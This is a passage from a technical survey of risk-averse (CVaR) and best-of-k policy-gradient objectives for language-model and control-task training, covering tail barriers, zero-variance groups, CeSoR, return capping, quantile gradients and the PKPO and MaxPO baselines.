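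They trained a simple linear policy with the standard CVaR estimator for 250 steps of 400 episodes each, with α = 0.05. At the start, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short route and 10% by the long one. The agent soon learned to avoid the short route, and the share of episodes taking the long route rose to as much as 50% around the fifteenth step. None of the long-route episodes fell in the worst 5%. After about ten steps, the worst 5% in most batches consisted entirely of episodes that scored −32, and the gradient was zero.

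The policy kept changing for a while because the optimizer carries part of each earlier update forward, and those updates had favored avoiding both the guard and the target. By the thirtieth step, about 90% of episodes reached neither.

| Training method | Average reward | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the average | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CVaR with a learned reward distribution | −32 | −32 |
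| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR, the paper's own method, changes both the tail level and the sampling during training. Its result shows that the linear policy could learn the long route. The method with a learned reward distribution failed in the same way, even though it predicts the full range of future rewards instead of relying on a few sampled episodes. Starting from a policy trained on average reward did not help either, because such a policy already prefers the short route.

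An agent that goes nowhere still has a better CVaR than one trained to maximize average return. A developer who compared the two only by CVaR could mistake the failure for a success.

Greenberg and colleagues designed the maze to show this effect, so it can't be used to estimate how often the effect occurs. A similar risk exists wherever many outcomes share the lowest possible score, as when a checker marks answers right or wrong.

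### Right-or-wrong rewards

When rewards are 0 or 1, every failure earns the same score, so a prompt with success rate p has a tail barrier of width 1 − p. If failures make up at least a fraction α of the answers, the worst α consists only of failures, and its average is zero. Otherwise the tail contains all the failures, and successes fill the remaining α − (1 − p). Hence

lower-tail CVaR = max(0, (α − (1 − p)) / α).

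*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), a theoretical paper on planning under uncertainty, derives an equivalent formula. For the upper tail, successes fill the best α completely once p reaches α, and before that they make up a share p/α of it:

upper-tail CVaR = min(1, p/α).

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives a general definition that leads to the same result. The definition replaces the probability x of exceeding each reward level with min(x/α, 1). The table shows both objectives at α = 0.1, with pass@10 for comparison.

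| Success rate p | Lower-tail CVaR | Upper-tail CVaR | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.000 |

Where the CVaR objectives are not flat, they rise with slope 1/α, so their gradient is ∇p/α, the average-reward gradient times a constant. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) shows that the quantile-based formula also holds for discrete rewards, so it gives the same gradient. CVaR therefore determines only which prompts train the model, not the direction of the expected update for each prompt.

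The lower tail selects prompts that the model has nearly mastered. At α = 0.1, prompts with a success rate below 90% have no effect on training. This suits a developer who wants to raise reliability from 95% to 99%, but one who hoped to concentrate on hard prompts would be training on easy ones instead.

The upper-tail objective is flat only at its maximum, but it reaches that maximum early. At α = 0.1, the gradient disappears once the model succeeds 10% of the time, even though ten attempts then produce a correct answer only 65% of the time. Pass@10 still has a useful gradient at that point.

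Estimating the quantile from a small group further restricts when the model receives a learning signal. With 16 rollouts and α = 1/8, the standard lower-tail estimator updates the model only if exactly one rollout fails. *Don't Let Gains FADE* analyzes the mirror case, the leave-one-out pass@k method, which updates the model only if exactly one rollout succeeds.

Pooling rollouts across prompts does not remove the barrier, because p is then the overall success rate. If a model fails on 40% of all rollouts, the barrier spans the worst 40%, far more than any usual α. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) likewise consider right-or-wrong feedback on a single question too coarse for a risk measure, and in *RiskPO* they score bundles of questions instead.

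### Zero-variance groups

Average-reward training has no tail barrier, since any rise in the success rate raises the average. But it gets no signal from zero-variance groups, where every rollout earns the same reward. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found such groups at rates of 28% to 45% in math training with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

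Across 245 training configurations, a higher rate of lost groups early in training was correlated with lower final accuracy and statistically explained 62% of its variation. The configurations also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can affect accuracy in other ways, so the correlation does not show how much harm the lost groups caused.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes training at the hundred-billion-parameter scale, observes that zero-variance groups occur early in training because a weak policy fails on every rollout, and late in training because a strong one succeeds on all of them. About 5% of groups in that project still had zero variance after several countermeasures. Some systems discard such groups and draw new prompts, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that DAPO, one of these systems, discards them only after generating their rollouts.

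When every rollout on an easy prompt succeeds, there is little left to learn, so giving those rollouts zero weight does little harm. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats groups of failures as the central problem, because the policy has produced no success to learn from. No weighting can reinforce a success when every rollout fails, so the developer needs more rollouts, easier prompts or help from outside the policy. In the Guarded Maze, by contrast, up to half of the episodes took the right route, and another weighting could have used them.

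Failures on a hard prompt contain some information, but very little. Averaged over failures, the score function is −∇p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so making failures less likely raises p on average. Averaged over successes, it is ∇p/p, which is (1 − p)/p times as large in magnitude. At p = 0.01, one success therefore provides, on average, a signal 99 times as strong as one failure.

He and colleagues recover a signal from zero-variance groups by adding invented reward values when they compute the group's mean and standard deviation. The real rollouts then get equal, nonzero weights. This lowered the rate of zero-variance groups to 11–18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points, but introduced some bias into the gradient.

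When the reward gradient is zero, any other terms in the training objective determine the update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a test on 190 math problems, each of which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had either solved in all 512 rollouts or failed in all 512. During training on these problems, the main influence was a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

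The loss of signal can be worse in safety training. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were trained on harmful requests, half of the groups of eight answers contained only unsafe ones. GRPO gives every answer in such a group zero weight, just as it does when all the answers are safe. On difficult requests, unsafe answers remained common and became more varied during training. The paper attributes this to a bonus for policy entropy, which spreads probability across unsafe answers when there are no safe ones to compare them with.

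### The weight of a lone success

Even when a group on a hard prompt contains a success, most of the signal rests on a single rollout. If one of n rollouts succeeds, the mean reward is 1/n and the standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n. GRPO's weights are then

success: (1 − 1/n) / (√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1),

each failure: (0 − 1/n) / (√(n − 1)/n) = −1/√(n − 1).

In a group of 8 with one success, the success gets a weight of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. In a group of 64, the weights are about 7.94 and −0.13. In a group of n, the success's weight is always n − 1 times a failure's in magnitude, so it balances the weights of all the failures combined. Centering alone produces this ratio, and dividing by the small standard deviation makes both weights larger.

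Hard prompts therefore behave much like a tail objective, even in average-reward training. Under plain REINFORCE, only successes contribute to the gradient, and they make up a fraction p of the rollouts. The argument behind the previous section's lower limit for CVaR then gives

variance / ‖∇p‖² ≥ (1 − p)/(pN),

with p in place of α. A prompt that the model solves 5% of the time has the same lower limit on relative noise as CVaR at α = 0.05.

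Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that earlier projects found hard tasks harmful and excluded them because these tasks often give no learning signal and occasionally produce large weights. Their remedy is to use larger groups. At a 5% success rate, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures rises from 34% with 8 rollouts to 81% with 32.

They tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks in simulated apps by writing code. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with groups of 32 rollouts completed 79.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 63.1% for groups of 8. The smaller groups used a quarter as many rollouts in total, so the gap overstates the effect of group size. Removing the hardest training tasks while keeping groups of 32 lowered the result to 73.5%. Each figure comes from one training run, but the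 last comparison suggests that hard tasks can help once groups are large enough to include some successes.

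## Sampling and reusing rollouts in risk-averse reinforcement learning

Researchers who train agents for simulated driving, robotics and similar control tasks have developed several remedies for the noise and vanishing signal of tail objectives. Some remedies make the simulator generate more tail episodes, and others keep the usual sampling but also use the episodes outside the tail. Language-model training differs in ways that affect every remedy. The randomness within an answer comes from the model itself, the reward often takes only two values and arrives only at the end, and many systems have no learned value function.

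### Sampling bad conditions more often

CeSoR, the method with which Greenberg and colleagues solved the Guarded Maze, is short for cross-entropy soft risk. Its sampler controls the conditions of an episode, such as whether a guard appears, and the agent does not observe the sampler's settings. Let D₀(C) be the original probability of a condition C and D(C) its probability under the sampler. A training step then has four parts:

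1. The simulator runs 20% of the episodes with conditions drawn from D₀ and the rest with conditions drawn from D.
2. Each episode from D gets the importance weight D₀(C)/D(C), which corrects for the altered sampling.
3. The cross-entropy method updates D so that the conditions behind the worst episodes become more likely.
4. The policy takes a CVaR gradient step on the weighted episodes.

The third part is often a simple average. In the maze, the new guard probability is the weighted share of the selected bad episodes that had a guard. A 1% tail contains too few episodes for a reliable update, so the method starts with the worst 20% of the current batch and moves toward the target tail over several steps. It uses the episodes from D₀ to estimate the true quantile. These episodes also keep every condition in the training data, in case a harmless one becomes dangerous as the policy changes.

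Suppose that the sampler raises the guard's probability from 20% to 80%. In 100 episodes, about 80 then have a guard, with weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 20 have none, with weight 0.8/0.2 = 4. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size for all 100 episodes is 100²/325, or about 31, so this sampling makes an estimate of the average reward noisier. But for an agent on the short route, the tail consists of guard encounters, and the sample now contains 80 of these instead of 20, all with the same weight.

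Greenberg and colleagues clip the weights to between 0.2 and 5. This avoids extreme values but adds bias. If the sampler makes a condition 20 times as common, the correct weight is 0.05. Clipping raises it to 0.2, so the update counts that condition four times as heavily as it should.

### Lowering the tail level during training

Better sampling does not cure blindness to success, because the optimizer still sees only the worst episodes. CeSoR therefore begins with the average reward and lowers the tail level gradually. At step m of M, the level is

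α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) m / (0.8 M)),

which falls in a straight line from 1 and reaches α after 80% of the steps. Early in training, the worst fraction α′ includes nearly every episode, successes among them. The schedule is a heuristic, and Greenberg and colleagues leave an adaptive version to later work.

In the maze, neither the sampler nor the schedule worked alone. Without the schedule, the long-route successes never reached the optimizer. The agent learned the short route when trained without the sampler, because early training was close to average-reward training. Greenberg and colleagues credit the sampler with keeping the agent cautious while α′ is high. But exact importance weights would cancel the sampler's effect on the expected gradient, so some of that caution probably comes from the clipping, which overweights dangerous conditions.

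Two further tests involved rarer events. In a driving game, the agent follows an erratic lead car for 30 seconds. The lead car picks a maneuver every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4% of episodes contain an emergency stop. At α = 0.01, with 400 episodes per step, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines' because the agent kept a safer distance. The standard CVaR method did worse than average-reward training even when measured by CVaR. In the other test, an agent assigns servers to user requests, and requests surge suddenly once every 72 episodes on average. CeSoR kept five servers running by default and added more during a surge, while the standard CVaR agent ran eight at all times.

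Mead and colleagues point out that training with this schedule can settle early on the average-reward policy and stay there when the risk-averse policy is very different.

### Choosing prompts and sampling bad answers

A language-model developer controls the prompts, so the closest counterpart to CeSoR's sampler would draw hard prompts more often and correct for the oversampling with importance weights. If hard prompts make up 10% of the training set and half of each batch, they get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the others get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Without the weights, the sampler would change the objective.

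Prompt selection for language models usually aims at training efficiency rather than robustness. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) notes this priority, and also that prompts are discrete texts without the numerical parameters that describe a simulated task. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) estimates a success rate for every prompt, raises the uncertainty of that estimate when the policy changes a lot, and favors prompts of intermediate difficulty. This preference suits right-or-wrong rewards, because the hardest prompts mostly produce zero-variance groups, but it directs training away from the lower tail.

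Sampling bad answers more often for a fixed prompt requires a second distribution over whole answers. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes learning one, since sampling normally and keeping only the worst fraction α of answers discards the rest. Importance weights are much harder to control in this setting because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If each of 500 tokens is 2% more likely under the policy than under the sampler, the answer's weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, which CeSoR's clipping range would cut to 5.

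Language-model agents are closer to the control setting because tools and simulated users add randomness that a developer can adjust. For example, if a simulated tool fails in 1% of calls, the developer could raise the rate to 10% during training and weight each failed call by 0.1.

The soft-risk schedule requires no control over the environment, but it helps little when rewards are right-or-wrong. At level α′, only prompts with a success rate above 1 − α′ contribute to the expected update, so lowering α′ amounts to average-reward training that gradually drops the hardest prompts. With a target of α = 0.05, α′ reaches 0.4 about halfway through training. From then on, prompts the model solves less than 60% of the time have no effect on the expected update.

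### Mixing in a policy trained on the average

Many tasks call for caution in only a few situations. A driver on an empty highway, for example, can simply follow the road. Luo and colleagues build this assumption into the policy:

π(a | s) = w(s) π_adj(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) π_avg(a | s).

Here s is the current state and a is an action. The policy π_avg maximizes the average reward, while the CVaR gradient trains the adjustable policy π_adj and the mixing weight w(s). In a small maze, the trained weight was high only near the start, where the agent must turn away from the short route. On the rest of the safe route, π_avg already chose the right actions.

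The average-reward policy learns from every episode collected so far, including those from earlier versions of the agent. It uses implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of actions from recorded data. It also raises rewards early in training, which helps move the tail out of a flat region.

Luo and colleagues tested the mixture with 15 to 80 episodes per update, depending on the task, and ten random seeds. In Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that earn noisy rewards in one direction, they used 15 episodes and α = 0.2. Three episodes then fall in the tail, and the one at the quantile has zero weight. Robots trained with the standard CVaR method barely moved from the starting point, while those trained with the mixture learned to move in the safe direction. On the driving game, CeSoR still did slightly better than the mixture, but the mixture matched it after adding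 CeSoR's sampler and schedule.

The mixture can fail when the cautious and the average-reward policies conflict. Luo and colleagues modified Lunar Lander, in which an agent lands a spacecraft, by adding zero-mean noise to the reward for landing on the right, so landing on the left did not lower the average reward. Mead and colleagues then added a 70-point bonus for landing on the right, so that the average-reward policy lands on the right and the cautious one on the left. With this change, the mixture converged to the average-reward policy.

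In a language model, w(s) could select between two models at every token. The assumption is plausible for safety training, since much of a typical answer needs no special caution. But both models would have to run for every token, and implicit Q-learning requires training value functions. Using a frozen pretrained model as π_avg would take less computation, but in Lunar Lander, freezing a pretrained average-reward policy gave a worse cautious policy. Luo and colleagues suggest that the frozen network had seen too few of the states along the cautious route.

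### Capping high rewards

Return capping replaces every reward R with min(R, C), where C is the cap, and then maximizes the average. As noted earlier, this solves the CVaR problem if C equals the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy. The proof rests on one inequality, which holds for any policy:

E[min(R, C)] ≤ α × CVaR + (1 − α) C.

The worst fraction α of a policy's episodes contributes at most α × CVaR, and each of the others contributes at most the cap C. If C is set to the α-quantile of the policy with the best CVaR, that policy reaches this limit exactly, because capping leaves its tail unchanged and all its other episodes reach the cap. No policy can exceed that value, and any policy that matches it must have the same CVaR.

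Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so Mead and colleagues estimate it during training and set a minimum for it. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum because it cannot exceed the best policy's quantile. As a stronger baseline, they applied PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, to only the worst episodes. They also made the Guarded Maze harder by removing the limit on step penalties.

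All six return-capping runs found the safe route. Of the six PPO runs, two found the safe route, one took the short route and three never learned to reach the target. None of the standard CVaR runs reached the target. In a road-navigation task, six of the eight PPO runs did about as well as return capping, but the other two never learned to reach the goal. The main advantage of capping in these tests was therefore consistency.

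Training sometimes worked better with a cap other than the theoretically correct one. In both maze versions, setting the minimum cap to the best policy's quantile led agents to settle on the short route before they discovered the long one. A lower cap made them indifferent to path length at first, which allowed more exploration. Lunar Lander needed a higher minimum, which Mead and colleagues took from an average-reward policy that required an extra 400,000 simulation steps to train.

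Return capping is the easiest of the control methods to apply to language models because it requires no control over randomness and no second policy. In the first section's group of eight, with rewards 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12, a cap of 4 makes the last five rewards equal to 4. Subtracting the group mean of 3.25 then gives weights of −2.25, −1.25 and −0.25 for the three worst answers and 0.75 for each of the others. All eight rollouts contribute to the update, but it no longer distinguishes between answers with rewards of 4 or more.

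The right cap differs from prompt to prompt, and a single cap for all of them would mostly penalize answers to hard prompts. If rewards are only 0 (wrong) or 1 (right), any cap between 0 and 1 multiplies every reward by the same constant, so the method becomes average-reward training.

### Weighting steps by their chance of ending in the tail

An episode that ends well may have gone through a dangerous situation, and the standard estimator learns nothing from it. Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, instead weight each step's reward rₜ by the predicted chance that the episode will end in the tail:

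Qₜ = P(R ≤ q | everything up to step t).

At the end of an episode, this probability is 1 if the episode is in the tail and 0 if it is not. Before that, it is the average of this final value over all possible continuations. Replacing the final value with its average leaves the expected sum unchanged, so for continuous rewards

α × CVaR = E[Σ Qₜ rₜ].

Two episodes with the same first ten steps now get the same weights for those steps, whatever happens later. Each term in the sum varies less than it would with a weight of 0 or 1. Because the terms depend on each other, Kim and Min do not prove that the whole gradient estimate also varies less.

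The method learns to predict Qₜ from the current state and the reward so far. These two inputs are enough if the policy depends only on the current state. Two correction terms account for how the quantile and the predictions change with the policy. Kim and Min set the size of these terms by hand, so the update is approximate.

The test environment was a version of blackjack in which the agent draws random numbers and receives a large penalty if their sum exceeds 21. With α = 0.1, the method reduced gradient variance from the standard estimator's 96.9 to 33.7 at the policy with the best average reward, a drop of about two thirds. Near the policy with the best CVaR, it reduced the variance from 24.7 to 6.7, or by about three quarters. It also reached the CVaR-optimal policy sooner than the standard method with the same learning rate and batch size.

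A second test, on stock trading, gives less evidence about the tail because its objective was the average return plus only a tenth of the CVaR, and the reported result was cumulative return.

Most language-model training rewards only the finished answer, so all earlier values of rₜ are zero and the weight on the final reward is again 0 or 1. Predictive weighting therefore reduces variance only if the developer also scores intermediate steps, as in some multi-step agent tasks.

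### Learning quantiles from every step

CVaR is the average of all the quantiles at levels below α. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use this identity to include the same quantity twice in the objective:

(1 − ω) CVaR + ω × (average of q(β) for β between 0 and α).

The two terms are equal, so the mixing weight ω affects only how the algorithm estimates the gradient. The first term uses the standard CVaR estimator. The second uses a network that learns v(s, β), the β-quantile of the future reward from state s.

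The algorithm trains this network on every step of every episode. After a reward r and a move to state s′, it draws a random level u and forms the target r + v(s′, u). It raises v(s, β) in proportion to β if the target is higher and lowers it in proportion to 1 − β if the target is lower. These changes balance when a fraction β of the targets lies below v(s, β), which makes v(s, β) the β-quantile of the targets. Building the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next is called dynamic programming.

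Actions whose targets tend to exceed v(s, β) get higher weights in the policy update. The relevant level β changes during an episode. After a low reward, the remaining steps must yield more to reach the same total, which corresponds to a higher quantile of the remaining return.

Luo and Delage compared five methods with 20 episodes per update and ten random seeds. The tail level was 0.1 in the maze and 0.2 in the other tasks.

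| Method | Maze | Lunar Lander | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR | No reasonable policy | Slower to reach high rewards | Cautious, but slow to learn |
| Predictive CVaR | Failed | Failed | High reward, not consistently cautious |
| Return capping | High reward, cautious in some runs | High reward, less cautious than quantile gradients | High reward, not consistently cautious |
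| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than standard CVaR | Faster than standard CVaR, slower than the rest |
| Quantile gradients | Consistently cautious | Highest CVaR | High reward and cautious |

The comparison may understate how well return capping can work. In the maze, Luo and Delage used the theoretically correct cap, which led agents to the short route in Mead and colleagues' experiments. They also left out the PPO-style updates that Mead and colleagues used. The advantage of quantile gradients in Lunar Lander and the pendulum task is better evidence, though all three tasks are small and have a cautious behavior that is easy to recognize.

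It is still unknown whether the quantile updates converge to the right policy from an arbitrary starting point. Luo and Delage suggest lowering ω to zero during training, so that the method becomes the standard CVaR estimator, with its existing guarantees.

For a language model, v(s, β) would have to predict the quantiles of the final reward from a partial answer, which brings back the large value network that GRPO was designed to avoid. With right-or-wrong rewards, every quantile at a level below the failure rate is zero, so the objective is still flat. But the policy weights come from a smoothed rule that also depends on how far a target lies above the estimate, so successes might still have some influence. Graded rewards, such as scores from a preference model, suit the method better.

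### Spending an evaluation budget on the tail

Estimating the CVaR of a finished system differs from training because the policy stays fixed and the goal is an accurate number instead of a gradient. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of model calls when making this estimate. The method applies when an evaluator can start from any intermediate state. When a model repeatedly reviews its own answer, the evaluator can do this by writing the current answer and confidence into a new prompt.

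The evaluator samples single steps and computes the distribution of final scores from them. If the same prompt can occur at several stages, one sample improves the estimate for all of them. The tail influence σ of a prompt measures how much the CVaR estimate varies with a single response to it. With nⱼ samples of prompt j, the expected squared error is approximately

Σ σⱼ² / nⱼ,

and for a fixed total it is smallest when each nⱼ is proportional to σⱼ. For two prompts with influences 1 and 3 and a budget of 100 samples, an even split gives 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20. Using 25 and 75 samples lowers this to 0.16.

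The influences are unknown, so the method estimates them from a small pilot sample. The pilot can miss a rare failure, and the prompt that causes it then gets too few samples. An "anchored" version protects against this by averaging the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the workflow reaches each prompt.

In CliffWalking, a standard navigation test, the plain method had 76% lower squared error than complete runs with the same number of steps. It was less reliable on language models. Bourigault and colleagues estimated the average score over the worst 10% of runs, using 50 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, six models and workflows of up to six calls. In the six-call workflow, the plain method had 38% and 77% more error than an even split for two of the models. The anchored version had only 5.6% to 9.3% of the even split's error and was the most accurate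 method for five of the six models. These experiments drew on stored response distributions, so they do not measure the cost of live model calls.

Targeting the tail has no advantage when failures are rarer than α. The worst fraction α then contains every imperfect run plus some perfect ones, and

CVaR = (average score − (1 − α) × highest score) / α.

CVaR therefore rises and falls with the average, so an allocation designed for the average works equally well and is easier to learn because it does not depend on a quantile. On financial questions from the FinQA dataset, where this was typically the case, combining the anchor with average-based shares did at least as well as combining it with tail-based shares.

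The method does not directly apply to training, because each update changes the response probabilities that the pilot measured. It could still help a developer choose between finished checkpoints based on their worst outcomes, if the workflow allows restarts from intermediate states.

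## Baselines for best-of-k objectives

A better baseline can reduce gradient noise in best-of-k training without requiring control of the environment or a second network. It extracts more information from the same rollouts and adds almost no compute. However, max@k scores a group of answers jointly, by their maximum reward, so a baseline that doesn't bias the average-reward gradient can still bias the max@k gradient.

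### Crediting k rollouts with their maximum

The simplest derivation treats k independent answers as one large action. The probability of that action is the product of the k answer probabilities, so the gradient of its logarithm is the sum of k score functions. REINFORCE then gives

∇ max@k = E[ max(R₁, …, R_k) × Σ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) ].

Without a baseline, the best-of-k gradient weights each of the k rollouts by the highest reward in the set. If one of eight answers is correct, the update reinforces the seven wrong answers as strongly as the correct one. This error averages out over many steps, because wrong answers also appear in sets with no correct answer, but each single step is very noisy. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the variance at order k. Averaging k rollouts in ordinary training gives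 a variance of order 1/k.

Their remedy is the leave-one-out method described earlier for right-or-wrong rewards. In its general form, it subtracts the best reward among the other k − 1 rollouts:

wᵢ = max(all k rewards) − max(the other k − 1 rewards).

The subtracted term does not involve rollout i, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Removing a rollout lowers the maximum only if that rollout is the unique best. The best rollout's weight is therefore its lead over the second best, and all other rollouts have zero weight. In the invented group of eight with rewards 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12, the best rollout's weight is 12 − 7 = 5 when k = 8.

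Tang and colleagues also tested a variant that subtracts the group's average weight from each rollout's weight. In the example the average is 5/8, so the best rollout gets 4.375 and each of the others gets −0.625. They present this as accepting some bias in return for lower variance. The subtraction cancels the maximum of all k rewards, so each rollout's weight becomes the average of the k leave-one-out maxima minus its own leave-one-out maximum. Each of these maxima is the best of k − 1 independent answers, so the expected update is exactly the gradient of max@(k − 1). A developer who samples eight rollouts and wants to train for the best of seven could therefore use this variant without bias.

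In a small test with 100 possible actions and k = 4, both variants raised the expected best-of-four reward faster than the average-reward gradient did, while the average-reward gradient raised the average reward faster. On competition math problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, both variants had only a slight advantage.

### Averaging over all subsets

This method ties k to the group size, but a developer may want to sample 16 rollouts per prompt and train for the best of four. Splitting the group into four separate sets of four would work but use only 4 of the 1,820 possible sets. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) averages over all of them. After sorting the rewards, a program can compute this average with a simple formula instead of listing the sets.

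Their method, PKPO, compares each rollout with every possible choice of k − 1 others. Let M be the highest reward among those others. The rollout's score is

sᵢ = average of max(Rᵢ − M, 0) over all choices of k − 1 other rollouts,

and its weight in the update is (k/N) sᵢ. With N = k there is only one choice, and the formula becomes the one from Tang and colleagues. The score measures how much the rollout raises the maximum of a set when it joins, and adding an answer can never lower a maximum. PKPO's weights are therefore never negative.

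In a group of four answers with k = 2 and rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the correct answer improves on all three possible partners and scores 1, while the wrong answers score zero. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, each correct answer improves on two of its three possible partners and scores 2/3, and the wrong answers again score zero.

Walder and Karkhanis compared the variance of six estimators on a problem with one parameter. The policy draws a number from a normal distribution, and the reward rises as the number approaches 1 but is zero above 1. A larger k favors a mean closer to 1, because a few failures matter less when only the best draw counts. PKPO had the lowest variance of the six.

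### Why an ordinary leave-one-out baseline is biased

Weights that are never negative have a positive average, which a baseline is meant to remove. Subtracting the average score of the other rollouts, as RLOO does with rewards, fails for max@k because each rollout is also used as a comparison when scoring the others.

Suppose that in a group of four with k = 2, rollout 2 is correct and rollouts 3 and 4 are wrong. If rollout 1 is wrong, rollout 2 scores 1, and the average score of rollouts 2, 3 and 4 is 1/3. If rollout 1 is correct, rollout 2 scores 2/3, and the average falls to 2/9. Using this average as rollout 1's baseline therefore exaggerates the value of success, because the baseline is lower when rollout 1 is correct.

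With right-or-wrong rewards the error changes only the length of the expected update for each prompt, and for k = 2 it is easy to calculate. The correct gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the success rate. The biased one is proportional to

(1 − p) + p/(N − 1).

In a group of four, the expected update is a third longer than it should be at p = 0.5 and four times the correct length at p = 0.9. In a group of eight, it is still 2.3 times the correct length at p = 0.9. The bias therefore shifts training toward prompts that the model already solves, which works against the purpose of pass@k.

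Takashiro and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations where they could calculate the true gradient. As they averaged more gradient estimates, up to a million, the error of PKPO's estimator kept shrinking toward zero, while the error of the version with the leave-one-out baseline stayed about constant.

### Leaving out two rollouts

MaxPO removes rollout i's influence on its own baseline by recomputing the other rollouts' scores without it. When it scores rollout j, it draws comparators only from the N − 2 rollouts that are neither i nor j, so the baseline is called leave-two-out. The method requires k to be at most N − 1. Its computation grows with the square of the group size but is negligible for groups of 16 to 64.

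The resulting weight has a simpler form. Let

uᵢ = average maximum over all sets of size k that contain rollout i,

vᵢ = average maximum over all sets of size k that do not contain it.

Takashiro and colleagues prove that PKPO's score minus the leave-two-out baseline equals uᵢ − vᵢ, the difference between how well sets perform with the rollout and how well they perform without it. This is the max@k version of a reward minus a leave-one-out average.

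These weights add up to zero in every group. Each set of size k contributes its maximum to the u of its k members and to the v of the N − k other rollouts. Since uᵢ averages over C(N − 1, k − 1) sets and vᵢ over C(N − 1, k), the two totals match because

k / C(N − 1, k − 1) = (N − k) / C(N − 1, k).

The table compares the two methods for a group of four with k = 2, leaving out the common factor k/N.

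| Correct answers in the group | PKPO, correct | PKPO, wrong | Centered, correct | Centered, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods have the same expected gradient, but the centered weights also use the wrong answers, which PKPO discards. With three correct answers, every pair contains at least one, so the centered weights are zero, while PKPO still reinforces the correct answers.

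With right-or-wrong rewards, the centered weights are the RLOO weights times a factor, which is 1, 1/2 and 0 in the three rows. The factor is the probability that k − 1 answers are all wrong when drawn from those left after setting aside one correct and one wrong answer. It is an unbiased estimate of (1 − p)^(k−1), the pass@k prompt weight from earlier without its constant factor k. MaxPO on a right-or-wrong task therefore amounts to average-reward training with each prompt weighted by this estimate.

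Walder and Karkhanis also derived a baseline that recomputes the other scores without rollout i, but they did not use it in their language-model experiments. It keeps the expected gradient correct, but the amount it subtracts is too large by a factor of N/(N − 1). In a group of four correct answers, it would make all four less likely.

### What centering saves and what it leaves unused

In a rough calculation, centering helps more at higher success rates. If all score functions have about the same length, the noise is roughly proportional to the average squared weight. For groups of eight with k = 2, centering reduces that average by about seven eighths at a success rate of 90% and by 42% at 50%. At 10%, it increases the average by 3% because the baseline is a noisy estimate.

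A baseline can remove only the average weight. PKPO's weights are nonzero only for correct answers, so the average is already close to zero when correct answers are rare. Under the same assumption about score functions, a constant baseline can reduce the average squared weight by a fraction no larger than the share of rollouts with nonzero weight. A baseline therefore helps least on hard prompts, where a clear signal matters most for pass@k training.

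Graded rewards reveal another limit. The table shows the weights for the invented group of eight, again without the factor k/N.

| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKPO, k = 2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.43 | 2.14 | 3 | 8 |
| Centered, k = 2 | −1.90 | −1.90 | −1.71 | −1.33 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.95 | 6.67 |
| PKPO, k = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 1 | 6 |
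| Centered, k = 4 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.69 | −0.11 | 5.60 |

PKPO gives the three worst answers no weight at k = 4. Centering brings them back into the update by making all three less likely, but by the same amount, so an answer with reward 4 is penalized as much as one with reward 1. In general, centering gives the k lowest-ranked rollouts the same weight, because the only set of size k whose maximum is among them is the set of those k rollouts, which counts equally for each. At k = N − 1, only the best rollout can therefore have a different weight from the rest.

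### Centering CVaR weights

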